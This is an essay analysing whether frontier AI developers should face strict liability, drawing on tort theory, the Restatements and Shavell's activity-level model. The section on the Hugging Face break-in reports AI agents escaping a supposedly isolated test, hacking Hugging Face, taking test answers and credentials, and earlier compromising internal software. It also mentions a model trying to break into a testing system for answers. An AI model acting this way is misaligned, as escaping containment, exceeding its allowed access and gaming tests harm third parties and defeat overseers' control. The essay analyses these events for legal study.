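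Migotti (2024), in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, argues that penalties are not prices, although some can easily be made to look like them. Migotti also denies that the two are equivalent in practice just because both attach costs to actions. Parking illustrates the difference. One driver pays $50 to park in a garage, and another pays a $50 fine for blocking a fire hydrant. Both lose the same amount, but only the second did something the city wanted nobody to do, and that would be true even if the city had set the fine too low.

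Nance (1997), in *Guidance Rules and Enforcement Rules*, blames the bad-man approach for economists' failure to see distinctions of this kind. What a rule requires is separate from what a court does to those who break it. Holmes's bad man needs to know only what the court will do, but a developer that wants to obey the law needs to know what the rule requires. Such a developer would behave differently under the two AI rules even if it would owe the same amount under both. Under the statute it would have to hold back any model it wasn't sure about, which at present means all of them, while under the charge it could release a model after deciding that the benefits were worth the likely damage and that it could pay for that damage.

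The change from lawbreaker to payer therefore matters, especially to developers that take the law seriously. Whether it is an improvement depends on the model. It seems reasonable to tell a conscientious company that it may release an agent that occasionally deletes files if it pays for the harm. But it could be a serious mistake to tell it the same about a model that might kill a great many people, and a legislature that thinks so has a reason to prefer a ban.

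### Frontier developers and everyone else

Gardner accepts the answer that people can avoid strict liability by staying out of an activity, but only when the activity is narrow. Someone who stays out of blasting has plenty of other ways to make a living. That answer is much less satisfying to someone who could avoid strict liability only by never going into business, or by never saying anything about other people. Gardner therefore treats strict liability as acceptable in narrow areas, with fault-based liability everywhere else.

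Training frontier models is about as narrow an activity as blasting, at least in the number of companies that do it. Each company chose to enter the business and could sell other software instead. Gardner's limit concerns how much else the person paying could do with their time and money, so the activity can be narrow even though its products end up in hospitals, banks and schools. A company that had already spent billions of dollars when the law changed has a stronger complaint, because it can no longer avoid having entered the business. But it can still stop releasing models, and a legislature could give it notice of the change.

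Ordinary businesses are in a different position. Suppose the charge applied to everyone who uses an AI agent, so that the billing firm in the hospital case owed the $40 million. The firm might have struggled to avoid the liability by not using agents, because its accounting software, email and telephone system may all have them built in, perhaps through an update that nobody at the firm noticed. Its competitors also use agents, so giving them up would come close to giving up the business.

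Shavell (2018) argues for abolishing a similar limit in American law, under which strict liability applies only to uncommon activities. The limit exempts common activities however dangerous they are, and he argues that hunting, construction and railways therefore cause more harm than they should. His argument is about the amount of harm and Gardner's is about assurance, so both could be right, and a legislature might decide that protecting more victims is worth giving defendants less assurance. Gardner allows for such trade-offs in private law, but this one is harder to justify for the billing firm than for a railway, because a railway knows it is engaged in the activity that makes it liable and the billing firm may not.

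A fairness argument also favours charging developers rather than users. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) proposes that people should pay for harm from risks that are greater than, and different in kind from, those their victims impose on them. Aircraft owners are strictly liable for damage on the ground because homeowners pose no danger to aircraft, but liability for a collision between aircraft requires negligence. Fletcher explains *Vincent* in the same way, because the ship endangered the dock without being endangered by it. If two sailors had tied their ships to one buoy in the storm, each would have endangered the other about equally, and strict liability would only have replaced the risk of suffering damage with the risk of having to pay for it.

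Businesses that use similar agents are roughly like the two sailors. The comparison is imperfect because a bank running ten thousand agents creates more risk than a shop running one, and some people use none. A frontier developer is more like the aircraft owner, because nothing a hospital does exposes the developer to a comparable danger.

If only the developer pays, the billing firm can keep using agents without fear of strict liability, though the agents will probably cost more as developers pass on the expense. Some companies fall between developer and user, such as one that retrains a model published for anyone to modify and sells it as its own product. That company knows what it is doing and could have sold something else, so it has little reason to complain if the charge covers it too.

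### Whether the payer has done wrong

Treating liability as a charge assumes that a developer which pays has done nothing wrong. Gardner disputes this. He accepts that strict liability is a predictable cost of going into blasting, but he thinks economists and accountants are wrong to identify that cost with the money. The money depends on how good the company's lawyers are, what its insurance covers and whether the victim has the resources to sue. For Gardner, the legal responsibility itself is a cost that comes before the money. Once a company goes into blasting, injuring someone with an explosion becomes a wrong on its part even if it was careful, though it might not have been one in another line of work. Liability can therefore be both a cost of doing business and a response to wrongdoing.

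This could undermine the whole answer to the impossibility objection. Even without the alignment statute, developers would still have a duty not to injure anyone, and no developer can be sure of fulfilling that duty either.

Several points support Gardner's view. If two companies blast all year and only one of them hurts somebody, only that one owes damages, so blasting alone can't be the reason for the liability. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong, and an insurer for a customer's, but the blaster pays for something it did itself. Lawyers also call what the blaster did a tort, which is supposed to be a wrong, and the tax reading makes that name misleading. The idea that careful people can do wrong isn't strange either. Gardner points out that people who hurt someone innocently often owe an apology, an explanation or some kind of repair.

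*Vincent* is an awkward case for Gardner. If the crew of the *Reynolds* had a duty not to damage the dock, they could fulfil it during the storm only by letting the ship go, which the judges thought highly imprudent. Gardner could consistently say that the crew had a good reason to break the duty and that the ship's owner had to make up for the breach afterwards. But nobody involved, except perhaps the dock owner, wanted the crew to do what this duty required, and the order to pay makes sense without such a duty.

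The best reply to Gardner is Boonzaier's thesis, *Duties in Tort Law and its Theory* (2020), which argues that many torts are breaches of duty but some are not, and that liability can be justified without a breach. Suppose a cricketer accidentally hits a ball through someone's window. An economist might say that the cricketer should pay because this will make cricketers more careful. If told that it wouldn't, the owner of the window would probably answer, "So what? You broke it!" The owner is pointing to what the cricketer did, which is a good answer whether or not the cricketer had a duty not to do it.

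Boonzaier relies here on what legal philosophers call the continuity thesis. People's reasons for not breaking a window remain after it breaks and become reasons to get it mended. Such a reason can be too weak to make it wrong to play cricket near houses but strong enough to make the cricketer pay for a broken window. Similarly, a developer's reason not to endanger hospital records may be too weak to make it wrong to release a useful, heavily tested agent, but it could easily be strong enough to make the developer pay for the records the agent destroys.

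This reply also improves on Fuller's. If damages were only a tax, it would be hard to explain why they should equal the hospital's loss or go to the hospital. Boonzaier can explain both without saying that the developer did wrong or treating the payment as a mere incentive.

Fletcher supplies another argument against Gardner. In the typical strict liability case, Fletcher writes, the risk is reasonable and courts will not issue an injunction against it. If injuring people by blasting is a wrong, it may seem odd that the neighbours can't have the blasting stopped. Gardner can answer that only the injury is a wrong. Nobody can tell which explosion will hurt someone until it does, so a court could prevent the wrong only by also stopping a great deal of blasting that is not wrong.

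Boonzaier's account seems better for *Vincent* and for the hospital's records, where full payment leaves little to complain about, but Gardner's seems better when someone dies. A company that killed a bystander and described the death as a charge it had incurred would seem to have missed something, even if it had been as careful as possible.

If Gardner is right about all these cases, the impossibility objection returns in a weaker form. A developer that breaks the surviving duty must repair the loss but need not be punished or accept blame. It couldn't be sure of avoiding the wrong, but Gardner thinks private law can often tolerate that. He also concedes that some tort liabilities can be read as taxes, if awkwardly. A legislature could remove most of the awkwardness by creating a duty to compensate without calling it a tort.

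### Writing the charge into a statute

Fuller's demand for a clear definition rules out the most obvious wording, a charge on "releasing a misaligned model". A developer couldn't tell whether it was doing that, so the charge would bring back the difficulty with alignment that it was meant to avoid. The definition has to use facts that the developer knows beforehand. California's SB 53, for example, counts a model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations, which a company can calculate before training begins. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, so a small but dangerous model would escape the charge. The legislature would also have to decide whether to cover models that a developer uses internally, since a charge on release alone would miss any damage they did.

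A careful developer whose model causes harm should then owe only compensation. If it also faced a fine, a recorded violation or the automatic loss of its permission to operate, the charge would become a sanction again. The permission must also be real, so one accident couldn't by itself entitle a hospital to an order taking the agent off the market. Legislators may find that hard to accept after a bad accident. They could still punish carelessness and concealment separately, just as tax authorities collect import tax from all importers but penalise only those who fail to report.

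Finally, a court has to be able to calculate the damages, and the developer has to be able to pay them. A court can base damages for the hospital's records on the $40 million it cost to rebuild them, but it can't calculate damages for a death in the same way. Cooter asks why the law doesn't permit everything and make people pay for the consequences, and part of his answer is that some losses have no price. For example, a parent may be unable to imagine any amount of money making up for the loss of a child.

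Cooter suggests calculating damages for such losses from the precautions that a community already expects. If people expect a company to spend $100 to reduce the chance of a child's death by 1 in 10,000, the damages for a death should be $100 divided by 0.0001, or $1 million. A company facing that liability has reason to spend up to $100 on the precaution. But the method requires an accepted standard of precaution, and none exists for alignment. Courts might borrow a figure from another field, but the figures differ enormously. Cooter cites a finding that the cost of each life saved under American safety regulations ranged from $100,000 for unvented space heaters to $72 billion for a 1987 standard on formaldehyde.

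Even if people agreed on a figure, damages calculated this way would no longer be a price in Cooter's sense. He says they can't compensate anyone, so their purpose is to deter people from falling below the community's standard. The idea of a charge on a permitted activity therefore fits the loss of a hospital's records much better than the death of one of its patients.

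## When an activity counts as abnormally dangerous, and whether frontier AI does

A legislature could impose a charge of this kind by statute. Without such a statute, the hospital would have to persuade a judge that releasing an AI agent, like blasting, is an abnormally dangerous activity ("ultrahazardous" in older cases). American courts decide which activities qualify using tests devised for things like reservoirs, explosives and toxic chemicals.

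The category of abnormally dangerous activities goes back to an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher*. John Rylands made a reservoir on his land, and the water burst through an abandoned mine shaft and flooded Thomas Fletcher's nearby coal mines, making them unusable. Rylands had not been at fault, but in 1868 the House of Lords held him liable anyway. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) explains that English courts now read the case as making people strictly liable if they bring something onto their land that would be dangerous if it escaped, provided their use of the land is "non-natural", which mostly means that it creates an unusually high risk. An ordinary bathroom doesn't create such a risk, so when one overflowed in a commercial building and damaged a dealer's books two floors below, the building's manager was not liable.

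### The two American tests

Section 520 of the American Law Institute's Second Restatement of Torts (1977) gives judges six factors to consider:

- (a) whether the activity carries a high risk of some harm to other people, their land or their belongings
- (b) how likely it is that any resulting harm will be great
- (c) whether reasonable care is unable to eliminate the risk
- (d) how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
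- (e) how unsuitable the activity is for the place where the defendant carries it on
- (f) how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

An activity doesn't need to meet all six factors to count as abnormally dangerous, but meeting only one is not enough. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) reports that most courts apply this version of the test. They usually start with factor (c), and if reasonable care would have dealt with the risk, they apply negligence instead of strict liability.

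Under Section 20 of the Third Restatement (2010), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it meets just two conditions. It must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The activity's location and its value to the community are no longer separate factors.

The Institute explains in its commentary, which Open Casebook reprints, why blasting is the model case. The blaster chooses to blast for its own benefit and almost certainly knows the danger. Flying debris or concussion is likely to cause harm despite every reasonable precaution. The blasting causes that harm "essentially on its own", and the typical victim has done nothing except own property nearby.

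Fuller would accept a special charge on an activity only if lawmakers defined the activity clearly, and Gardner's defence of strict liability relies on people knowing when they are engaged in an activity subject to it. Blasters know this, but a company doing something new may find out only after an accident, once a judge has weighed six factors to decide whether the activity is abnormally dangerous. Later companies would have that precedent to guide them, but the first AI developer to lose such a case would have had little warning apart from law professors' arguments.

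### The chemical spill near Chicago

The best-known modern application of the six factors came in a lawsuit over a leaking railway car. In January 1979 the chemical company American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and highly toxic liquid used to make plastics and fibres, into a leased tank car. A week later, workers in a rail yard just south of Chicago saw the liquid gushing from an outlet with a broken lid. About a quarter of the load leaked, and the authorities evacuated nearby homes for a few hours. The state ordered the small railway that ran the yard to clean up the spill, which cost the railway $981,022.75. The railway sued Cyanamid, arguing that shipping the chemical in bulk through a big city was abnormally dangerous.

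The trial judge agreed, mainly because the yard adjoined a residential area. Cyanamid had argued that companies ship acrylonitrile almost every day. The judge answered that common usage depends on how many people take part in an activity, regardless of how often they do it, and that very few people ship 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile.

The appeal court reversed. In *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co*, Posner (1990) used the example of an 1822 New York case in which a man landed a hot-air balloon in somebody's vegetable garden. A crowd rushing to rescue him trampled the vegetables, and the gardener recovered the loss from the balloonist. The balloonist had not been careless, because nobody then could land a balloon on a chosen spot. The only ways to prevent such accidents were to fly somewhere emptier or to fly less, and strict liability gives a balloonist a reason to consider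 both.

Posner therefore started with (c). Negligence is the normal rule, and there is no need to replace it where reasonable care can prevent the harm. He found that somebody's carelessness had caused the Chicago leak, and that a properly maintained tank car posed a negligible danger. He distinguished a Washington state case in which a petrol tanker's explosion had destroyed any evidence of negligence. He also did not think that sending the chemical around Chicago would obviously help, because American railway lines meet in big cities and a detour could mean a longer journey on worse track.

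He also doubted that the railway had sued the right company. Cyanamid shipped the acrylonitrile, but another company's train carried it to Chicago. He wrote that abnormal danger is a "property not of substances, but of activities", so the chemical's toxicity did not settle whether shipping it by rail was abnormally dangerous.

Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, agrees with the outcome of the case but attributes some questionable logic in the decision to the Restatement. Sykes would have rejected the claim because the railway was itself in the business of moving such cars and had accepted the risk. A hospital that has never dealt with an AI developer has a much stronger claim than that railway.

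### When nobody can guarantee safety

A developer's best objection to a statute that requires aligned models is that nobody can guarantee a model's safety. In a lawsuit over an abnormally dangerous activity, admitting this helps the hospital, which has to show that serious risk remains despite reasonable care. The balloonist had to pay because no one could have steered better. Likewise, a developer that proves it ran every known test also gives the judge evidence that those tests are not enough.

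The developer could argue instead that more careful testing would have caught the problem. But the hospital could then sue for negligence, on the ground that the developer should have done that testing.

A better argument for the developer is that an activity isn't highly dangerous just because its safety can't be guaranteed. METR thought Anthropic could not confidently rule out misalignment in its models, but METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low. A judge could take that either way. Under the Second Restatement's six factors, a small chance of an enormous disaster counts under factor (b), the likelihood that any resulting harm will be great, but not under factor (a), a high degree of risk. Under the Third Restatement, the plaintiff would have to show that the risk remaining after reasonable care was highly significant. Uncertainty about the risk doesn't show that, although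 a judge might reasonably find it alarming.

The first condition also depends on the state of the science. If balloonists had learned to control where they landed, negligence law would have been enough to handle trampled crops. Similarly, if researchers found a reliable way to align models, a developer that used it could argue that care now removes the risk and that courts should return to judging it under negligence. Frontier AI therefore best fits the category of abnormally dangerous activities when a duty to build aligned models would be hardest to meet.

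### Training, internal use and release

Only a few companies train frontier models, so training easily counts as uncommon. But a model can't do harm unless someone runs it. In the Chicago case, the railway claimed that moving acrylonitrile through the city was abnormally dangerous, not that making it was. A judge might likewise treat training as a kind of manufacture and look for the danger in what the developer did next, unless the model caused harm during training.

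Internal use is the frontier AI activity most like blasting. Ramakrishnan reports that developers run their most powerful models inside the company, mainly to speed up their own research, and that many hope eventually to automate it completely. The developer does this for its own benefit and knows of the risk, and harm can occur without a customer's mistake. The people at risk may not know that the model exists. The developer would reply that companies everywhere use AI internally, so a claimant would have to define the activity more narrowly, perhaps as running models more capable than any on the market.

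In a hosted release, the developer keeps the model on computers it controls and customers use it over the internet. The developer can watch for problems, block some requests and withdraw the model, so care can remove more of the risk than it could if customers had their own copies. But the developer still operates the model every time a customer uses it, which makes the developer look more like a blasting contractor who takes orders from customers than a shop that sells dynamite.

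An open-weight release lets anyone download a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and then run or modify the model. The developer can't monitor or recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. More risk therefore remains despite reasonable care than in a hosted release, which favours the claimant. But the developer's lack of control also makes it harder to say that its own activity caused the harm, because other people decide what to do with the model.

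### Proposals to include frontier AI

Henson applies the six factors to a tool that health systems use to choose patients for extra care. A 2019 study found that it often passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected. The tool predicted what patients would cost rather than how much care they needed, and Black patients had historically spent less on healthcare, partly because they had less access to it. Henson argues that doctors could not have removed this risk because they could not see the data behind the tool, and that even its designers did not understand how it was going wrong.

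The example fits the doctrine poorly. Under the Third Restatement, the danger must remain even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, including the designers, who could have had the tool predict illness instead of cost. Posner would probably have seen it as a case of negligence, like the badly maintained tank car. And if the dangerous activity is a doctor's use of the tool, as Henson describes it, the obvious defendant is the doctor, not the developer.

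Henson's comparison with nuclear power is more persuasive for frontier models. In both cases, the people who built the technology acknowledged that it might do enormous harm they did not fully understand. She would drop the factors about common usage and place in AI cases. She proposes strict liability only for physical injury and property damage from abnormally dangerous uses of AI.

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development with blasting and with keeping a pet tiger, whose owner must pay if it bites off someone's hand, even if the owner took reasonable precautions. Weil makes the same argument in a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, and thinks negligence law can't properly address the decision to release a dangerous model at all. Weil concedes that covering software development would significantly extend existing law, but considers the extension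 consistent with the reasons behind that law. The tiger comparison is useful because an owner may understand tigers well and still not know what a particular one will do. But experts disagree widely about the risk from frontier models, while everyone agrees that tigers are dangerous, so a judge would have to decide which experts to believe.

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI calls for strict liability at least where harm results from the danger inherent in building systems with unpredictable capabilities. That wording avoids an objection in *Rethinking Robot Liability* (Henderson 2026), which opposes strict liability for AI as a whole because an AI-enabled treadmill is much less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. Henderson is right that "AI" is too broad a category, but that doesn't mean training or running frontier models is too broad as well, even though the same model may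 be used for tasks as different in risk as writing a wedding speech and looking for flaws in a bank's software.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) starts from developers' own reports that their models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that safeguards are bound to be imperfect. Porcaro concludes that advanced AI creates "some degree of risk to digital infrastructure" that nobody can fully remove. That is true, but driving and surgery also leave some degree of risk. Under the Third Restatement, the claimant has to show that the remaining risk is unusually serious.

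Porcaro suggests that courts might hold the company hosting a model and the user jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from either. In the hospital case, the billing firm could then owe $40 million for using an agent in the ordinary way. Making only developers liable would avoid this.

### Dangerous things in other people's hands

Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would accept any of this. They have generally refused to impose this kind of strict liability on people who sell or distribute dangerous things rather than use them. In a 1985 case about a gun, Oregon's highest court said the danger had to be inherent in the activity and not come from improper use. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet and steals the money. He thinks virtually no court would make the developer pay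 merely for releasing the model.

This is a strong objection to strict liability for misuse, but it is weaker when an agent goes wrong by itself. Nobody misused the agent that deleted the hospital's records. If the developer was also running the agent on its own computers, it would be hard to call the developer a mere seller.

Ramakrishnan considers a narrower rule that would apply only to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, but finds it difficult to say which capabilities those are. If the rule covers a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, a court would then have to decide whether it also covers a model that can find weaknesses in sophisticated software, or one that can find them only in simple software. The differences between these models are in how much harm each is likely to do and how good a reason there is to release it,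 and a jury would consider both in a negligence case anyway.

A court or legislature has to decide which activities count as abnormally dangerous, but once it has, claimants don't have to argue the point again. Blasting is already classed as abnormally dangerous, so someone whose window is broken by a blast doesn't have to prove that it is. But blasting has stayed much the same, while the abilities of AI models change every few months, so a threshold set for AI this year may be out of date by the time a case reaches trial.

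### Common activities

Dangerous capabilities are also likely to spread. Ramakrishnan cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in April 2026 that the company's newest model, which was very good at hacking, was "not a special model". Clark expected other companies to match it soon, and open-source Chinese models to match it within a year and a half. The Third Restatement excludes every activity in common usage, so Ramakrishnan expects frontier models to become increasingly hard to bring within the rule.

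Courts may not have to wait for that, because, as Shavell shows, they interpret "common" very broadly. An activity can qualify because a large share of the community engages in it, as with driving, or because it is pervasive even though only one company carries it on, as with a gas company whose pipes run everywhere. Courts have classed fireworks displays, crop irrigation and the transport of hazardous substances as common, though they have not always agreed. They now normally apply negligence to damage that aircraft do on the ground, which Fletcher used in 1972 as an example of strict liability.

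Training would still be uncommon on the trial judge's view in the Chicago case. But a developer whose models run inside the software of banks, schools and hospitals looks much like the gas company. Internal use is easier to call uncommon, because the public doesn't use the models a developer keeps in-house.

Shavell argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon. He imagines one person in a community who does something so dangerous to the neighbours that strict liability would be worthwhile. If many people there start doing the same thing, each of them endangers the neighbours as much as the first person did, and the total harm is larger. But none of them is strictly liable any more, because the activity has become common. Applied to AI, the requirement would relieve developers of strict liability just as dangerous models became widespread.

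According to Shavell, the condition also had little support in earlier cases or legal writing when the advisers who drafted the First Restatement introduced it in 1938, perhaps because it was a convenient way to limit strict liability. Shavell found no other country that limits strict liability in this way.

Posner defended exempting common activities from strict liability on the ground that if an activity is as common as driving, people probably either don't regard it as very dangerous or have found ways to do it carefully. That is a sensible guess when a judge knows little about the danger, but a judge who has already found that a serious risk remains despite reasonable care doesn't need to guess. Shavell's argument against the exemption therefore seems right about danger, though lawmakers might still have other reasons to exempt common activities, such as the benefits they bring to everyone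 else.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how the doctrine might work. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran the test in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, and left off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking so that it could see their full ability. The models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took the answers to the test (OpenAI 2026).

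One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which carried out most of the breach, was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the digital keys its services use. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models, and it did not yet know whose AI was responsible (Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the models were its own, and a week later it disclosed that they had also got into four accounts on other services. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI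 by the time OpenAI realised it was responsible, according to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites.

OpenAI and Hugging Face have worked together on the investigation, but suppose Hugging Face had sued and asked the court to treat OpenAI's activity as abnormally dangerous.

A court would first have to define the activity. "Developing software" would not qualify as abnormally dangerous, because it is common and mostly harmless. "Testing the hacking ability of a highly capable model with its safeguards off" is a much stronger candidate. Ramakrishnan's objection about sellers doesn't arise, since OpenAI had not sold or released the prototype and was running it for its own purposes. The facts are also close to those of *Rylands*, because the prototype escaped from OpenAI's own premises, where OpenAI was keeping it, and was the kind of thing that would be dangerous if it escaped.

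Hugging Face would have a harder time showing residual risk. OpenAI's later technical report says that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The report also describes earlier warnings. In May, agents had used internal software in unexpected ways to communicate with each other, and in early July they compromised the same software and caused an outage. This sounds like the broken lid on the tank car. If OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by monitoring the test better, or by running it on computers with no route to the internet, Posner would have required Hugging Face to prove negligence, and it would have had a good deal of evidence.

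Hugging Face could answer that the judge should look at the activity in general, not only at this accident. Posner rejected strict liability partly because a well-maintained tank car is hardly dangerous, and nobody can confidently say the same about a well-run test of a model that is good at finding unknown ways out. OpenAI itself expects such incidents to become more common. Porcaro mentions that a model tried to break into the UK AI Security Institute's testing system to find answers to an impossible problem. So the risk was foreseeable and may well remain even with reasonable care, but one badly monitored test is weak evidence of how much risk would remain in a well-run one.

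The common-usage factor would probably favour Hugging Face for now, since few organisations have such models to test. OpenAI calls the tests routine, but on the trial judge's view in the Chicago case, that would not make them common. The Second Restatement also considers the activity's value, so OpenAI could argue that developers need such tests to find out how dangerous a model is before they release it. The Third Restatement does not treat value as a separate factor.

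Causation would be unusually easy to prove in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI has admitted that its models were responsible. The agents also acted largely on their own, as an explosion does. They used weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, but Hugging Face wouldn't share the blame for that, just as the owner of a house with thin windows doesn't share the blame for damage from an explosion next door. Claimants without such an admission would have much more trouble proving what happened.

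The claim would most likely fail because of the type of harm. The Third Restatement requires a risk of physical harm, and the Second refers to harm to people, land or belongings. The agents copied data and used credentials, but as far as Hugging Face could tell, they did not injure anyone or break anything. Hugging Face still had its datasets, and its loss was mainly the cost of investigating and securing its systems, plus any loss of the data's secrecy. Porcaro admits this obstacle but thinks that courts might stretch the doctrine, especially where an attack on computers also causes physical harm, and that state legislatures could change the rule.

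The hospital's claim is stronger if the court treats its deleted records as damaged property. But Sykes notes that strict liability generally extends only to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a blaster's lorry hits a parked car on the way to the site, the car's owner has to prove negligence. A judge who classed frontier AI as abnormally dangerous because a model might help someone make a biological weapon could therefore reject the hospital's claim. To recover the $40 million without proving negligence, the hospital would need a ruling that agents are abnormally dangerous because they may destroy other people's data.

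## How liability changes the amount of risky activity

Posner's balloonist could have reduced the risk by flying less, though not by steering better. The idea that accident law should influence decisions such as how often to fly owes most to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he proposed that, apart from doing justice, accident law should minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of preventing them. He counted both because preventing accidents can be too expensive. He pointed out that people built the tunnel under Mont Blanc expecting about one worker to die for every kilometre.

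Calabresi compared two ways of reducing the total. Officials can decide which acts are too dangerous and forbid them, or the law can make people pay for the accidents their activities cause and let them decide whether to carry on. To show how paying affects behaviour, he imagined two societies. In Athens, car owners pay for car accidents through their insurance premiums, while in Sparta the state pays out of general taxes. No official forbids an Athenian businessman to buy a second car, but he may decide that taxis are cheaper because the car would raise his premium. In Sparta he buys the car, since his taxes will be the same either way.

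A statute requiring aligned AI would prohibit developers from building misaligned systems, whereas strict liability would let them build such systems but charge them for any harm that results. A court applying strict liability has to work out what was damaged and who caused it, which can be hard, but it doesn't have to decide what alignment means. Calabresi expected any real legal system to use both prohibitions and charges, because a community wants some activities banned even if the people doing them would pay for the harm.

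### Who is best placed to decide

In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed that courts put the cost of an accident on whoever is in the best position to weigh the danger against the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. A court deciding a negligence case does that weighing itself, but under this test it only has to choose who should do it. For example, a judge who doesn't know whether a factory needs a $5 million filter may still be confident that the factory's engineers can answer the question better than the people living downwind.

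In the hospital case, the hospital knows what its records are worth, but it had never heard of the agent. The billing firm chose to use the agent and could have limited which systems the agent could access, but it knows little about how often the agent misbehaves. The developer has the test results and can retrain the agent, withdraw it or decide not to release it.

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil says the main advantage of liability is that the government doesn't need to know which steps would make a system safe. Finding out is left to the companies, which have most of the expertise. Weil doesn't think they know yet either, but a company that isn't confident in a system could wait six months for better tools to inspect it. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) adds that developers are best placed to find other ways of reducing the risk, such as changing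 a system's basic design or spending more on alignment research.

Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, a party can be the right one to hold liable even if it can't prevent the accident. A developer that can't align its agent, and so can't comply with the alignment statute, may still be better able than the hospital to judge whether the agent is worth the risk, and it can hold the agent back if it isn't.

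The best-placed party may still be poorly informed, though. METR doubted that Anthropic's own methods would detect a higher risk from its models. A developer that wants to release a model also has a motive to believe the risk is small. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits can discourage companies from investigating, because a worrying test result may later help a claimant win punitive damages. Strict liability would only partly remove that fear, since juries could still award more against a company that knew of the danger.

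The developer still seems the best party to hold liable for harm that comes from an agent's own tendency to misbehave. That may change if the billing firm gave the agent an administrator's password it didn't need, because the firm was then better placed to prevent the accident. Courts could then hold the firm liable for its carelessness.

The hospital should usually take precautions too. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, warns that it can be misleading to look for the one party who can avoid an accident most cheaply. If the developer could prevent a $100 loss for $10 and the hospital could prevent it for $20, only the developer should act. But often neither can remove the whole risk, so both should take some precautions. Good backups reduce the damage from a rogue agent however well the developer tested it. A hospital has a reason to keep backups if it expects to lose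 part of its award for being careless.

### Four deployments

Calabresi's argument doesn't make clear what strict liability could improve if courts applying negligence already make everyone take every worthwhile precaution. Shavell (1980) answered this in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* by separating the care level (how many precautions someone takes each time) from the activity level (how much of the activity they do). Under negligence, a driver who always drives carefully owes nothing to the pedestrians he hits, so he may go for a drive on a whim, even though each extra mile adds to the expected number of accidents. Under strict liability, he has a reason to go only if the trip is worth more to him than the expected harm.

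Shavell's measure of social welfare, in slightly different letters, is:

u(s) − s[x + p(x)L]

Here s is the number of times someone does the activity, and u(s) is the total benefit they get from it. Each time, they spend x on care. The probability of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident causes a loss of L. The expression in square brackets is the average cost to society of doing the activity once. The best amount of care minimizes that cost. With that much care, it is worth doing the activity again if the extra benefit exceeds x + p(x)L.

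A strictly liable developer pays for both its precautions and the harm it causes, so its profit equals Shavell's measure of welfare. Under negligence, a developer that takes due care pays only the cost of its precautions, x, and the victims bear the expected harm, p(x)L. The developer therefore keeps adding deployments until another one is worth only x to it.

Suppose a developer can offer its agent to four industries, one after another, starting with the one that will pay most. The four deployments are worth $100 million, $60 million, $30 million and $12 million to the developer. Taking care costs $10 million each time and reduces the expected harm to strangers from $70 million to $40 million. Nobody knows how to reduce it further. The developer's gain from each deployment, in millions of dollars, is then:

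| Value of the deployment | Cost of care | Expected harm despite care | Developer's gain under negligence | Developer's gain under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| 60 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| 12 | 10 | 40 | 2 | −38 |

The developer takes care under either rule. Under negligence, spending $10 million on care saves it from liability for $70 million, and under strict liability the same spending reduces its expected damages by $30 million. But the number of deployments differs. Under negligence the developer makes all four, because each is worth more than the $10 million it spends on care. It gains $162 million and strangers lose $160 million, so society as a whole gains $2 million. Under strict liability it makes only the two most valuable deployments, which together produce a social gain of $60 million. (With no liability at all,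 it would skip the care and make all four, and society would lose $78 million.)

The $30 million deployment illustrates Shavell's point most clearly. The developer takes every known precaution and comes out $20 million ahead, but the deployment makes society worse off because it causes $40 million of expected harm to people who get nothing from it. A court that looks only at the developer's testing will find nothing wrong.

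Shavell's result depends on the strong assumptions that companies respond only to average gains and losses, that courts measure harm correctly, and that lawsuits cost nothing. The example also assumes that the developer can pay damages and is paid for every benefit others receive.

The most doubtful assumption for AI seems to be that the developer knows how much harm to expect. If it thinks each careful deployment will cause $15 million of harm when the true figure is $40 million, it will make the $30 million deployment even under strict liability, and the social gain falls from $60 million to $40 million. If it thinks the figure is $1 million, it will make all four deployments, just as it would under negligence. Weil argues that liability works even when people disagree about the risks, because damages depend on the injuries that actually happen, but the developer has to decide whether to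 deploy before it knows what those damages will be. An overconfident developer can learn from a series of small judgments against it, but may learn too late if the first accident is enormous. Weil's earlier *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) suggests compulsory insurance, partly because an insurer is likely to be more cautious than the developer.

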